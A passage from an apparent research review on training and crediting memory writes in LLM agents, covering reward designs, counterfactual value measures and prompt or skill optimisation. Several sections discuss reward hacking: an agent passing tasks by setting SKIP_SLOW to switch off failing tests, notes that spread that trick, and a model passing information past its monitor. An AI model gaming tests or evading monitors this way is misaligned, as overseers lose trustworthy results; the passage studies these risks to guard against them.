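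With only the answer-based reward, the system answered 65.8% of questions correctly and 28.3% of its memories were vague. Adding the judge's score raised accuracy to 69.2% and reduced vague memories to 22.4%. Further rewards for choosing what to record and for using memories well raised accuracy to 72.9% and reduced vague memories to 19.6%. We expect vagueness to fall when training penalises it, so the rise in accuracy is better evidence that the judge helped.

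Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, trained a writer that processes a long text in chunks, and they built its reward from the same four ingredients that SkillOS later used. For the writes made at chunk t, it is

r = answer accuracy + valid commands + 0.05 × compression + 0.1 × content check

Accuracy and compression depend on the final memory bank, so every write in the sequence shares the same scores for them. The other two terms are scored separately for each write. One is the content check, in which Qwen3-32B classifies each write as valid or invalid for the type of memory it changes, such as a list of facts or a list of dated events.

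Training raised the average score over seven datasets from 0.389 to 0.642, but only to 0.543 when Wang and colleagues left out the content check. That is a large effect for a term with a weight of 0.1. One likely reason is that the check gives different writes different rewards, whereas a shared accuracy score gives good and bad writes the same reward.

The compression term shows that a plausible local measure can reward writes that hurt later performance. Raising the term's weight from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the average score to 0.525. On one dataset, the bank shrank from 6,500 tokens to 800, and the score fell from 0.658 to 0.176 because the writer had discarded information the reader needed.

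Neither judge had to predict whether a note would be useful, which is harder than checking whether it is accurate or in the right place. Judges often misjudge memories even when they know the outcomes. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 language models pairs of memory records, along with the original text and the final outcomes, and had them pick the better-managed record. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, choosing correctly in 74.75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

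The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the type of fault in the record. In long documents, it recognised the record with missing information 91–93% of the time, but the record with irrelevant clutter only 48–53% of the time. For one conversational memory system, Tang and colleagues paired records that both led to the right answer, even though one had skipped some updates. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly in 45.9% of those pairs. On similar pairs from a system that labels each memory with its topic, it was right 84.3% of the time. When both answers were right, judges tended to prefer whichever record came first.

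Newer models did better in this test, so current ones may have improved on these January 2026 results. The results still suggest that a trainer relying on approval should expect clutter to get through, and that labelling memories could make judging easier.

### Hy-Memory tests each write with questions

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* describes a more elaborate mixture. A team at Tencent trained only the writer, a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. The writer reads a long interaction in chunks of about ten turns and updates the memory bank after each chunk. The unit of training is a window of up to five chunks. For each window, the trainer runs eight attempts, each starting from a copy of the same bank.

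Once the writer has processed the whole window, the system tests the bank. It retrieves memories for each question, a frozen reader answers from those memories alone, and a frozen judge compares the answer with a reference. The judge never sees the memories. Chunk t's score has three parts:

- **Recall.** Most of these questions concern facts introduced in that chunk, such as an exact version number or the plan that a new plan replaced. Some are traps about things the writer should not have stored, such as the assistant's generic encouragement. A trap earns credit when the answer is that the bank contains no such record.
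- **Evidence used in later answers.** Other questions require facts from several chunks. The judge has a list of which chunk introduced each fact, and it credits chunk t according to how much of that chunk's evidence the answer recovered.
- **Growth penalty.** This depends on how many tokens the chunk added to the bank relative to its own length. It is zero below one threshold, reaches 1 at a higher one, and rises slowly at first.

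The combined score is

s[t] = 1 × recall[t] + 2 × evidence[t] − 0.3 × growth[t]

The full formula can also pass recall scores from later chunks back to earlier ones, but the authors set the discount factor for this to zero. Suppose a chunk has three factual questions that score 1, 0.5 and 1 and a trap that scores 1. Its recall is 0.875. If its evidence score is 0.6 and the bank grew to halfway between the two thresholds, the growth penalty is about 0.18, and

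s = 0.875 + 1.2 − 0.055 = 2.02

The trainer compares this score with the scores of the other seven attempts at the same chunk. One attempt can therefore receive a positive advantage for its second chunk and a negative one for its fourth.

This is a form of outcome grading, because the reward depends on whether a reader can use the memory. But the questions come from a model that read the conversation and picked out what was worth remembering, so a detail it didn't ask about earns no reward, however useful it might prove months later. The fixed reference answers do leave less room for reward hacking than a task whose tests an agent can switch off.

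The traps probably had a small influence on training. The data contain 164,576 ordinary recall questions but only 8,599 traps, about one for every seven chunks. Coding conversations have just 178 traps for 5,187 chunks. So in most chunks, storing too much is directly discouraged only by the growth penalty, which is at most 0.3.

After each window, the trainer adds up the chunk scores for each of the eight attempts and carries the best bank forward. The writer therefore practises on banks it produced itself, but these will tend to be better than the banks it inherits in use, when it gets only one attempt per window. The method also gives a write no credit for benefits in later windows, because the trainer has already updated the weights by then.

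The model's average score across four memory frameworks, with six measures each, rose from 47.66 to 55.49. Claude Opus 5 averaged 54.62 as the writer in the same tests. The gain was 13.8 points in Mem0 but only 1.5 in MemOS. It was 5.9 points in EverMemOS, which was not used in training, so the writer had learned more than the formats of particular frameworks.

We can't attribute this gain to the combined score alone, because it includes any improvement from an earlier stage in which the writer learned to match the outputs of a larger model, Hy3. Hy3 itself averaged 51.63 as a writer, so imitation probably doesn't account for the whole gain. But the paper reports no ablations of the traps, the evidence credit, the growth penalty or the chunk-by-chunk comparison, and it acknowledges that recovering a fact does not prove that a particular write caused the correct answer.

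### Waiting until the next task is known

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Memory*, avoid grading a write by its future usefulness. Their system, JitMem, stores the complete trajectory of each task that its own judge rates as successful. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves similar trajectories, and a trained model, the curator, turns them into a short briefing. The agent attempts the task with the briefing, and the agent's score is the curator's reward. The briefing is written and used in the same episode, so that episode's score is enough to grade it.

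The curator can write different briefings from the same trajectory, depending on the new task. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, it draws advice about heating food from a past trajectory when the new task is to put a hot potato in the fridge. When the task is to put a newspaper on the sofa, it draws advice about placing objects from that same trajectory.

With Qwen3-8B as both curator and agent, JitMem completed 77.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 32.8% of WebShop tasks, about 16 points more than SkillOS on each. The SkillOS figures are identical to those Ouyang and colleagues published, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues' ablations are firmer evidence. Condensing trajectories before storage lowered an untrained curator's success by 1.7–2.9 points on ALFWorld and 6.8–8.2 on WebShop. Hiding the new task from the trained curator lowered success by up to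 11.4 points on ALFWorld and 10.4 on WebShop. Giving it no trajectories lowered success by up to 14.8 and 15.2 points, which indicates that it was using past experience and not just its own knowledge of the tasks.

JitMem needs an extra model call for every task, and its simple keyword search may work less well as the bank grows. It also still makes one decision at write time: whether to keep the trajectory. Suppose an agent passes a task by setting SKIP_SLOW, and the judge accepts the result as a success. The trajectory enters the bank, even though no reward encouraged the agent to leave the trick for others. If a later briefing recommends the trick and the score goes up, training reinforces the curator for recommending it.

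### Weighing the two kinds of reward

Grading by later outcomes can show that a note is useful even when no judge would have predicted it. A note's usefulness depends partly on its reader, as the mismatched pairs in Xiong and Tan's tests showed, and a judge who sees only the note can't know how a particular reader will respond to it.

A defender of approval could reply that the judge should get more information. It could see a profile of the reader, like the one EASE gives its writer, or study how earlier notes worked out. Studying earlier notes brings back some of the danger, because a judge that learns from past scores may learn to approve of notes that raised scores through a hack. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest letting the agent explain why its action will help, but they warn that this makes it easier for the agent to mislead the overseer within a single step.

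Grading by approval inevitably loses some useful writes, because the approver can't always see their value. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled expert players before it turned out to be brilliant, and an approver who shared their view would have given it no credit. The equivalent in memory might be a cryptic note that works well for reasons nobody can see. Developers who want to audit the memory bank may be glad to do without such notes.

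Critics of outcome grading object that it also rewards ways to score highly that nobody has thought of. Its defenders can answer that developers should find and close these routes, as Hy-Memory's traps are meant to do for excessive storage. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised developers to try better monitoring before resorting to MONA, which they considered probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. But a monitor can only catch what it recognises, and the loan model passed nationality along without alerting its monitor. Monitoring doesn't seem to have caused the model to hide the information, since it behaved much the same in a run where the researchers had accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

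Grading by approval can teach an agent to write notes that impress the judge. One defense of approval is that a single note is easier to check than a strategy spread over several episodes. For example, an overseer can start Redis and run the tests, or look up what SKIP_SLOW does. This defense is convincing for a one-line note, but much less so when a judge has to assess hundreds of entries at once, so approval works best when the overseer grades small changes.

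Adding the two rewards together does not combine their advantages. With the later score and the overseer's estimate both included, the total reward for the SKIP_SLOW note is −0.05 + 0.50 + 0.02 = +0.47. Approval can then stop the agent from writing the note only if the overseer recognises the trick and penalises it by more than the outcome reward. MONA is valuable because it doesn't require that recognition, but this benefit disappears once later scores enter the reward. SaliMory and Mem-α show a different benefit, which is that a judge can make outcome training more effective.

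The better choice therefore depends on how far a developer can trust the later score. For questions with known answers about a conversation, outcome grading is a strong choice, and adding a judge's local checks makes the credit more precise. When a note can change how a later task is tested, grading by approval alone is safer. How much this would reduce performance is unknown, because none of these experiments trained a memory writer that way.

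## How can the worth of a memory be measured?

Even when a developer trusts the later score, it doesn't show how much any one note contributed to it. The quantity a trainer needs is the note's counterfactual value:

value of a write = average later score with it − average later score without it

The tasks, the reader and the rest of the memory bank have to be the same with and without the note. In the two-episode example, the note's value in episode 2 was 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. A real agent either has the note or doesn't, so an ordinary run supplies only one of the two averages, and the other has to be estimated.

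### Counting successes

The cheapest substitute is the success rate of the tasks that retrieved the note. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, turns this into a statistic called Memory Worth, which needs only two counters per note:

Memory Worth = successes / (successes + failures)

Only episodes in which the agent retrieved the note count toward the ratio. Simsek proves that, under certain conditions, the ratio converges to the probability of success when the agent retrieves the note. One condition is that this probability stays constant. Simsek stresses that the ratio measures association, not causation, so it can be far from the counterfactual value.

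Suppose an agent retrieves note A only for easy tasks, which succeed 80% of the time with or without it. It retrieves note B only for hard tasks, which succeed 35% of the time with B and 15% without it. Memory Worth is 0.80 for A and 0.35 for B, but A has a value of 0 and B has a value of 0.20. A system that deleted every note with a Memory Worth below 0.40 would delete B, the only useful note, and keep A.

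Simsek simulated this problem with 100 memories of known usefulness. When the agent retrieved eight of them at random for each task, the rank correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness reached 0.89 after 10,000 episodes (1 would be perfect agreement). In another version, 30 very useful memories were retrieved only in hard tasks, which had a base success rate of 0.28, compared with 0.78 for easy tasks. The correlation fell to −0.33, so Memory Worth tended to rank useful memories below useless ones. Counting only the hard tasks raised the correlation to just 0.14.

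Another error arises when memories are retrieved together and so share a result. Simsek paired a memory with a usefulness of 0.90 with one of 0.05, and the agent always retrieved both. Each ended with a Memory Worth of about 0.49. Their scores separated clearly only when the agent retrieved the good one alone in about 30% of episodes. A test with real sentences and an ordinary embedding search had a similar result. One memory explained how to reverse a Python list, and the other described list methods in general, which didn't help with reversing. Both finished at 0.77 because the search retrieved both for questions about Python.

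Memory Worth can still show that a note has gone out of date. In the experiment with real sentences, no language model read the notes, and an episode succeeded if the retrieved text contained the right keywords. A fact about Czechoslovakia gave the right answer for the first 100 episodes, but later questions were about the period after the country dissolved. Its Memory Worth fell from about 0.97 to 0.17, while the other memories that Simsek tracked ended between 0.73 and 0.77. A drop like that is a good reason to recheck a note, though it doesn't prove that the note caused the failures. Keeping two counters also helps to distinguish a note with 80 successes in 100 uses from one with 8 in 10, which has the same ratio but much less evidence behind it.

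SkillForge's success rates and MemRL's Q values are statistics of this kind. So is the score that Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Memory Agent*, keep for each card in a memory of lessons about spatial reasoning. Every card that the agent retrieves for a task gets the task's whole reward, and the card's score is

(λv₀ + c) / (λ + n)

where n is the number of uses, c is the total reward from them, v₀ is a starting value and λ sets how slowly the score moves away from it. Over five benchmarks, the system averaged 1.7 to 2.9 points more than the best alternative, depending on the model. That gain belongs to the whole system. But on one benchmark accuracy was highest when similarity and this score had equal weight in choosing cards, so the score seems to help even though it can't separate the contributions of cards retrieved together.

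Such statistics are more misleading when the notes have less effect on the result, and investing is an extreme case. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) studied agents that choose a portfolio on each date with lessons from earlier dates in the prompt. Each date is scored separately, so it counts as an episode. The study calculated two numbers for each lesson. Outcome credit is the average score of portfolios drafted with the lesson, and contribution is that average minus the average for drafts without it on the same date. On three benchmarks, outcome credit had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the result of splitting the money equally among all assets, which mostly reflects the market. Its correlation with contribution was between −0.03 and 0.11, so an agent that relies on outcome credit mostly learns which lessons it happened to retrieve before the market rose.

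### Running the same tasks with and without memory

Running the same task with and without memory removes the effect of the task's difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against scoring the agent with memory only on tasks that have a relevant record while scoring the agent without memory on a broader or harder set. It also points out that an agent given a distilled lesson may beat an agent given nothing just because some useful text from the earlier attempt reached its prompt. Giving a third group the raw trajectory shows whether the distilling helped.

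An average difference can hide the tasks that memory made worse. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) counts both the tasks that memory rescued, which succeeded only with it, and the tasks it broke, which succeeded only without it. In 120 paired runs on formal verification problems, the paper's own method rescued 17 tasks and broke 11, for a net gain of 6. ReasoningBank had a net loss of 5 on the same kind of problem. Some of these changes are probably chance, because a model that attempts a task twice doesn't always get the same result. Comparing two sets of runs without memory would show how many.

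These comparisons measure the worth of a whole memory bank, as when Luo and colleagues blanked their agent's files. To measure the worth of a single write, a trainer has to compare the bank just before the write with the bank just after it.

### MGPO and the gain from one rewrite

Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *LEARNING WHAT TO REMEMBER*, use that comparison as a training signal in their method, Memory Gain Policy Optimization (MGPO). A writer reads a document in chunks and, after each chunk, replaces the memory with a new version of at most 256 tokens. A frozen reader then uses the memory to help extract information from a chunk.

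Let F(t, j) be the reader's score on target j, the information to be found in chunk j, when it has the memory as it stood after rewrite t. The reader and the target don't change, so F(t, j) − F(t−1, j) is what rewrite t added for that target. The *memory gain* of rewrite t is the sum of these differences over the current target and all later ones:

MG(t) = Σ [F(t, j) − F(t−1, j)], for j = t, t+1, …, N

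Suppose a document has three chunks and the scores are as follows:

| Memory given to the reader | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After rewrite 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| After rewrite 2 | – | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| After rewrite 3 | – | – | 0.60 |

In normal use, the reader always has the latest memory, so it scores 0.30, 0.70 and 0.60. The other figures come from extra runs during training. The gains are

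MG(1) = 0 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90

MG(2) = 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10

MG(3) = 0.10

Rewrite 1 has no effect on the score for its own target but greatly improves the scores for the next two. Rewrite 2 comes just before the highest score, 0.70, but the memory it replaced would already have scored 0.60 on that target, and the rewrite removed something needed for target 3.

*Inherited utility* is what the old memory would have scored anyway on the remaining targets:

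Φ(t) = Σ F(t−1, j), for j = t, t+1, …, N

For rewrite 2, this is 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30. Because a rewrite also affects the rewrites that follow, MGPO trains it on a return G(t), which adds the gains of all later rewrites to its own. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves the actual scores from rewrite t onward minus the inherited utility:

| Rewrite | Actual scores from here on | Inherited utility Φ | Return G |
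|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Without the subtraction, rewrite 2 would have a return of 1.30, more than twice that of rewrite 3, even though rewrite 3 improved the memory and rewrite 2 made it slightly worse.

Subtracting Φ(t) doesn't change the writer's expected gradient, because Φ(t) depends only on the old memory and the remaining targets, which are settled before the writer produces its new memory. Under own-episode credit, the benefit of an inherited note dropped out for the same reason, and the choice to write the note got no credit for the later score. In MGPO, the return already includes the later scores, so the subtraction removes only noise. With an untrained writer, Tang and colleagues found that it cut the variance of the gradient by 24.9% (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 42.6%). The expected gradient stays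 the same for the underlying objective, but not for each actual update, which also involves clipping and rescaling.

An 8-billion-parameter writer was trained on SciREX, a collection of scientific papers. The reader has to find the methods, tasks, datasets and metrics behind each paper's results and link those that belong together. Training the writer raised the reader's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, from 37.8 to 51.3 for entities and from 15.5 to 26.5 for relations. The average memory shrank from 202 tokens to 43. With no memory, the same reader scored 40.0 and 18.0, which is better than it did with the untrained writer's memories. Compared with no memory, the trained writer added 11.3 points for entities and 8.5 for relations.

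Tang and colleagues also trained writers with three other kinds of credit:

- **Terminal** credit uses only the final score for the document.
- **Factual** credit adds up the actual scores from each rewrite onward, without subtracting inherited utility.
- **Myopic** credit counts what each rewrite adds for its own target only. In the example, that is 0, 0.10 and 0.10.

Only the full memory gain consistently beat having no memory on both entities and relations. The terminal version also used differently constructed targets, so it is fairer to compare the full version with factual credit. These two have the same expected gradient, so factual credit's worse result presumably comes from noise, and longer training might narrow the gap. The error bars cover only repeated evaluations of the trained writers, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

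MGPO's sequence is one document, not a series of separate episodes. The memory starts empty for each paper, and all the chunk scores go into one return. The formula would work for a stream of separately scored tasks, but filling in the table for N targets would require N(N + 3)/2 scores, or 65 for ten tasks. That is manageable when each score takes one call to a reader, and Tang and colleagues needed only 8.3 reader runs per document because they skipped chunks without labelled targets. A coding agent would have to make 65 full attempts instead of 10.

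### Deleting an entry and answering again

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HINDSIGHT MEMORY-PRM*, start from the finished memory bank and work backwards. (A PRM, or process reward model, scores individual steps instead of only the final result.) They train a writer to manage the memory of long conversations. One episode is a session of about 22 turns followed by a quiz, which works as follows:

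1. The system retrieves entries for a question. A fixed reader answers and lists the entries it used.
2. If the answer comes from one known turn of the conversation, the system deletes the entry that the reader cited for it, retrieves again and has the reader answer again.
3. The entry receives credit according to what happened.

| Result for the entry | Credit |
|---|---|
| Not retrieved | 0 |
| Retrieved, and the answer was correct | 0.3 |
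| Also cited by the reader | 0.6 |
| Also, deleting it made the answer wrong | 1.0 |
| Cited for a wrong answer that deleting it made correct | −1.0 |

A single rerun is informative only if the answer depends on a single fact. With ordinary benchmark questions, removing the source turn led to a wrong answer just 5.2% of the time, and Jia and colleagues estimate that each question would need about 340 reruns. So they had a model write new questions and kept only those that the reader got wrong without any of the conversation, right with the source turn alone, and wrong with everything except that turn. For these questions, removing the source turn led to a wrong answer 98.7% of the time.

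Deleting an entry from the memory bank is a weaker intervention than removing a turn from the conversation, because the bank may hold the same fact twice. Deleting an entry made a correct answer wrong in 68% of cases. In most of the other 32%, a duplicate or near-duplicate took the entry's place. Jia and colleagues therefore leave the value of those entries at 0.6 instead of treating them as worthless.

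Training with the quiz score alone reached 63.4% accuracy on unseen conversations from LoCoMo. A version with a learned critic and credit for retrieval and citation reached 70.2%, and adding the deletion results raised that to 77.5%. In a placebo run, Jia and colleagues gave full credit to the same number of cited entries but shuffled which ones got it. Accuracy was 70.5%, so the gain from adding the deletion results came from knowing which entries mattered.

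Retrieval logs can reveal the worth of many memory entries without a rerun. In one test, 74.6% of the entries had never been retrieved, and deleting all of them changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Deleting the 7.2% that the reader had cited lowered accuracy by 12.4 points.

Deleting a finished entry isn't quite the same as never having written it. A writer that skips a fact in turn 3 might store it in turn 9, or a later merge might have nothing to attach to. Jia and colleagues checked this on 300 memory operations by replacing each with no action and replaying everything that followed. The credit from the quiz had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the replay results overall, 0.78 for new entries and 0.61 for merges. The credit was too high for some early writes whose absence later merges would have made up for, and too low for some that later merges built on.

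*Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes the same kind of replay for an agent that searches for documents. At every step, it removes each of the ten documents shown, one at a time, keeping the log up to that point and rerunning the rest. How useful a document looked when it was retrieved did not predict how much it affected the outcome, which is a reason to be cautious about grading notes by how useful they look.

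A trainer can also compare several possible memories without deleting anything. *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) samples several memories (G) from the same history, several summaries (J) of each memory and several answers (K) from each summary. A memory's credit is mainly the average reward of the answers produced from it, which reduces the influence of any one lucky answer. But the method requires G × J × K answers per question, and it ranks the memories against each other without showing whether any of them is better than having no memory.

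### Write or discard?

The tests so far need to see the later question. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation*, train a router that has to decide as soon as a fact arrives. During training, the reward for writing the fact is

r(W) = EM(W) − EM(D) − λₛ

EM, or exact match, is the share of questions about a fact that the model answers correctly after the router writes the fact to memory (W) or discards it (D). λₛ is a penalty for storage, and discarding gives a reward of 0. Suppose λₛ is 0.08, and the model answers 20% of the questions correctly without the fact and 90% with it. The reward for writing the fact is then 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.62. If the model already answers 95% correctly without the fact and 98% with it, the reward is 0.98 − 0.95 − 0.08 = −0.05, so the router should learn to discard it.

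Li and colleagues tested this on streams of facts mixed with later questions. With that storage penalty, the router kept 77.0% of the facts and the model answered 86.35% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.79% when all facts were kept and 38.02% when none were.

Fine-tuning the model on facts from memory changed the value of those facts. Of the 23,104 facts that the model had needed memory for, it could answer questions about 10,683 unaided after fine-tuning. But it now needed memory for 1,752 of the 7,099 facts it had previously known. With a higher storage charge, the router kept 32.1% of the facts after fine-tuning, down from 64.8%. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, so a trainer who measures a note's value early in a run may have to measure it again later.

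### Notes that overlap or depend on each other

Suppose note A gives the address of a server and note B gives the command for restarting it. The agent succeeds with probability 0.80 if it has both notes and 0.40 otherwise. In a different bank, notes C and D are duplicates, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.80 if it has either of them and 0.40 if it has neither. The value of each note depends on the method of measurement:

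| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one note and keep the other | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Add the notes in alphabetical order | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average over having and lacking the other note | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The deletion test counts the benefit of A and B twice and gives the duplicates C and D a value of 0. A clean-up that removed every note with a value of 0 would delete both duplicates and lose 0.40. MGPO measures gains in the order the rewrites are made, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it assigns a joint benefit to whichever rewrite makes that benefit visible. Earlier rewrites still get some credit because their returns include later gains.

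The average in the last row is called the *Banzhaf value*, and MemTrial estimates it for the four lessons it retrieves on each date. Drafting a portfolio with every combination of lessons would take 16 drafts, so Wu and colleagues use only the eight combinations with an even number of lessons. Each lesson is in four drafts and absent from four, and its estimated contribution is the difference between the two average scores. All eight drafts are scored on the same market, so the part of the score they share cancels out. However, a lesson's estimate also includes any effect that the other three have only in combination. The complementary notes and the duplicates both have a Banzhaf value of 0.20, so a developer who wants to know which notes are safe to delete still has to look at the combinations.

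### Rare uses and the price of certainty

Suppose a note explains how to renew a security certificate, which one task in 200 requires, and raises the chance of success on those tasks from 0.20 to 0.90. Averaged over all tasks, the gain is only 0.0035. A test of 100 randomly chosen tasks has a 61% chance of including none that involve the certificate, in which case the note would appear worthless. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by writing a question for each stored fact, but their test then measures only whether the note can answer its question and not how often that question will come up.

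A lesson's past value may also fail to predict its future value. On one of MemTrial's benchmarks, the lessons had a detectable effect on about 85% of days, but their earlier contributions did not predict their later ones. Wu and colleagues therefore have the system predict each lesson's contribution before the outcome is known. The system acts on its estimates only after its predictions have been significantly better than chance on new dates, and otherwise stays close to an equal split of the money. On two benchmarks where the estimates proved unreliable, it finished at most 2.2% below the equal split. The best competing agent that learned from experience finished 15% to 38% below it.

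All of this takes extra computation. MemTrial makes eight drafts for every decision, and the deletion test roughly doubles the computation needed for Jia and colleagues' quizzes. Small effects also take many more attempts to detect. In the two-episode example, about 20 attempts with the note and 20 without were enough. By the same standard, a note that raises success from 0.50 to 0.55 takes about 800 attempts of each kind. Few developers will repeat a long coding task that many times to evaluate one line of text.

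### Which reader, and by what route?

The value of a note also depends on who reads it and what else is in the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that retrieval may help only when a summariser shortens its output, so removing retrieval from a system with a summariser measures its worth only in that system. Xiong and Tan found that a mismatched reader can do worse with a writer's skills than with no memory. But the MGPO writer, trained with one reader, improved the scores of six, though the gain for entities ranged from 2.7 to 11.3 points. When Jia and colleagues changed the model that answered and judged the questions, their lead over Mem0 shrank only from 7.8 points to 6.9. The difference may arise because facts from a text suit more readers than advice about how to act, but these studies differ in too many ways to confirm that.

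None of these measures shows whether a score rose legitimately. The SKIP_SLOW note, which switches off the tests that usually fail, has a counterfactual value of 0.50 when measured by the score, compared with 0.30 for the honest note. Deleting the SKIP_SLOW note and rerunning the task would confirm that it made a difference. MGPO has the same expected gradient as training on the actual scores, so it would also reinforce the trick, with less noise.

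Jia and colleagues tried five ways of gaming their own system, including copying quiz questions into entries and planting instructions to cite an entry. All five lowered the result by 3.1 to 9.4 points. But their judge sees only the question, the reference answer and the reader's answer, so an entry can affect the grade only by changing the reader's answer. A coding agent that can switch off its own tests isn't limited in this way, so a developer who measures a note's effect on the agent's score also has to measure it with a second grader that the note can't influence.

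## What happens when memory text is optimised directly against a scorer?

Later scores can shape a memory bank even when the agent's weights stay fixed. The developer has a language model propose an edit to the text the agent reads, runs some tasks with the edit, and keeps it if the score rises. This is bank selection repeated many times. The text might be a system prompt (standing instructions that open every context window), a list of strategies or a skill. Later episodes read the version that was kept.

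### Three methods and the feedback they need

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that keeps a pool of candidate prompts and repeats three steps:

1. The system picks a prompt that holds the best score on at least one validation task and runs it on a small batch of practice tasks.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors, and rewrites the prompt.
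3. The system runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score goes up, it scores the prompt on the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation tasks. It raised the average test score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 45.2 to 54.9 across six benchmarks. Training the model's weights with GRPO instead gave an average of 48.9 and took 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA took at most about 7,000.

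GEPA needs a scorer it can call thousands of times. Two other methods skip the retest and rely on a model's interpretation of what happened. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a "playbook" of short entries. One model role attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third adds them to the playbook. The lessons can be based on correct answers or on signals from the task itself.

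On AppWorld, where the agent can see whether its code ran, a playbook raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4 when it was built with the correct answers and to 57.2 when it was built without them. Labelling terms in financial reports gives no such signal. On that task, the agent's accuracy was 70.7% without a playbook. When it built one as it worked, accuracy rose to 76.7% if it saw the correct answers and fell to 67.3% if it didn't.

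*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that never sees correct answers, so the model has to judge its own work as it rewrites its memory. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% after it stored a short program that tries the possible combinations. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gained much less, because it solved too few hard problems and filled its memory with flawed strategies. On two financial benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found that Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 3.7 points below a no-memory baseline when it worked without correct answers, and 2.7 points above it when it had them.

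Occasional bad feedback does limited damage. Zhang and colleagues added harmful lessons to the financial playbook. With one harmful lesson every five steps, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% for a clean playbook. Accuracy fell below the starting level, to 66.7%, only when every step produced a harmful lesson. A scorer that makes the same mistake every time is closer to this case than to occasional bad feedback.

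A rise in the score can mislead because the winning text may have scored well by chance, may fit only the practice tasks, or may exploit a flaw in the scorer.

### Luck

Suppose a developer tests 16 texts on 50 tasks, and the agent's true success rate is 0.60 with every one of them. A measured rate then has a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.069. The highest of 16 independent results is on average about 1.77 standard errors above the true rate:

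expected best score ≈ 0.60 + 1.77 × 0.069 = 0.72

The developer seems to have gained 12 points by choosing among equally good texts. On 50 new tasks, the chosen text would average 0.60. The best of four texts would appear to score about 0.67, and with 800 tasks the best of 16 would appear to score about 0.63. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because all the texts face the same tasks, and some tasks are so easy or so hard that luck hardly matters.

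An edit can also pass GEPA's first check by luck. If the agent passes each task with probability 0.60, an edit that leaves this probability unchanged will still beat the original on a batch of ten tasks 41% of the time. The larger validation set rejects many of these edits, but GEPA's final choice is again the candidate with the highest of many noisy scores.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore report results on separate test tasks, where the chosen prompt sometimes does worse than the starting prompt. On IFBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions, a variant of GEPA that also merges prompts chose a prompt that scored 28.2, compared with 36.9 for the starting prompt. The chosen prompt must have done at least as well as the starting prompt on the validation tasks, or the system wouldn't have returned it.

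### Fitting the practice tasks

A text can also score well because it contains details of the tasks it was developed on. To measure how much this matters for skills, Piao and colleagues compared six ways of producing one. In the simplest, a model writes a skill once and never changes it. The other five (SkillGen, Trace2Skill, SkillOpt, EvoSkill and GEPA) revise the skill over up to 20 rounds of practice.

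All six used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and the same tasks from six benchmarks, which cover spreadsheets, bug fixing, scientific visualisation, medical questions and two kinds of biomedical data analysis. Piao and colleagues froze every final skill before running it on the test tasks. They then compared its gains over the same agent with no skill:

retention = gain on test tasks − gain on practice tasks

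On the spreadsheet benchmark, the agent with no skill passed 42.5% of the practice tasks and 27.5% of the test tasks. Measured against those baselines, the skills did as follows, in percentage points:

| Method | Practice gain | Test gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written once | +10.0 | +5.0 | −5.0 |
| SkillGen | +12.5 | +5.0 | −7.5 |
| Trace2Skill | +12.5 | +10.0 | −2.5 |
| SkillOpt | +25.0 | +12.5 | −12.5 |
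| EvoSkill | +17.5 | +2.5 | −15.0 |
| GEPA | +5.0 | −7.5 | −12.5 |

In 21 of the 36 combinations of method and benchmark, the skill raised the practice score. Of these 21 skills, five kept their whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Ten of the 36 test scores were lower than the score with no skill. Every skill helped with medical questions, even though the test questions came from specialties not covered in practice, but none helped with the bioinformatics tasks.

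The skills that carried over badly often applied a fix for one task to every task. One skill named particular columns and an output file as though every task had them. Two edits from a single SkillOpt run show how the practice score can favour the wrong change. In round 2, the method added general checks on required files and table sizes, which raised the practice score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. In round 9, it made an instruction to create a summary file apply to every task, not only those that require one. This raised the practice score by 5 points but lowered the test score by 5.

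The counts are rough because the test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks, so a single task could move a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points. Luck must also explain some of the lost gains, since the methods tended to keep edits that happened to score well. Luck doesn't explain the column names and compulsory files, which are visible in the text.

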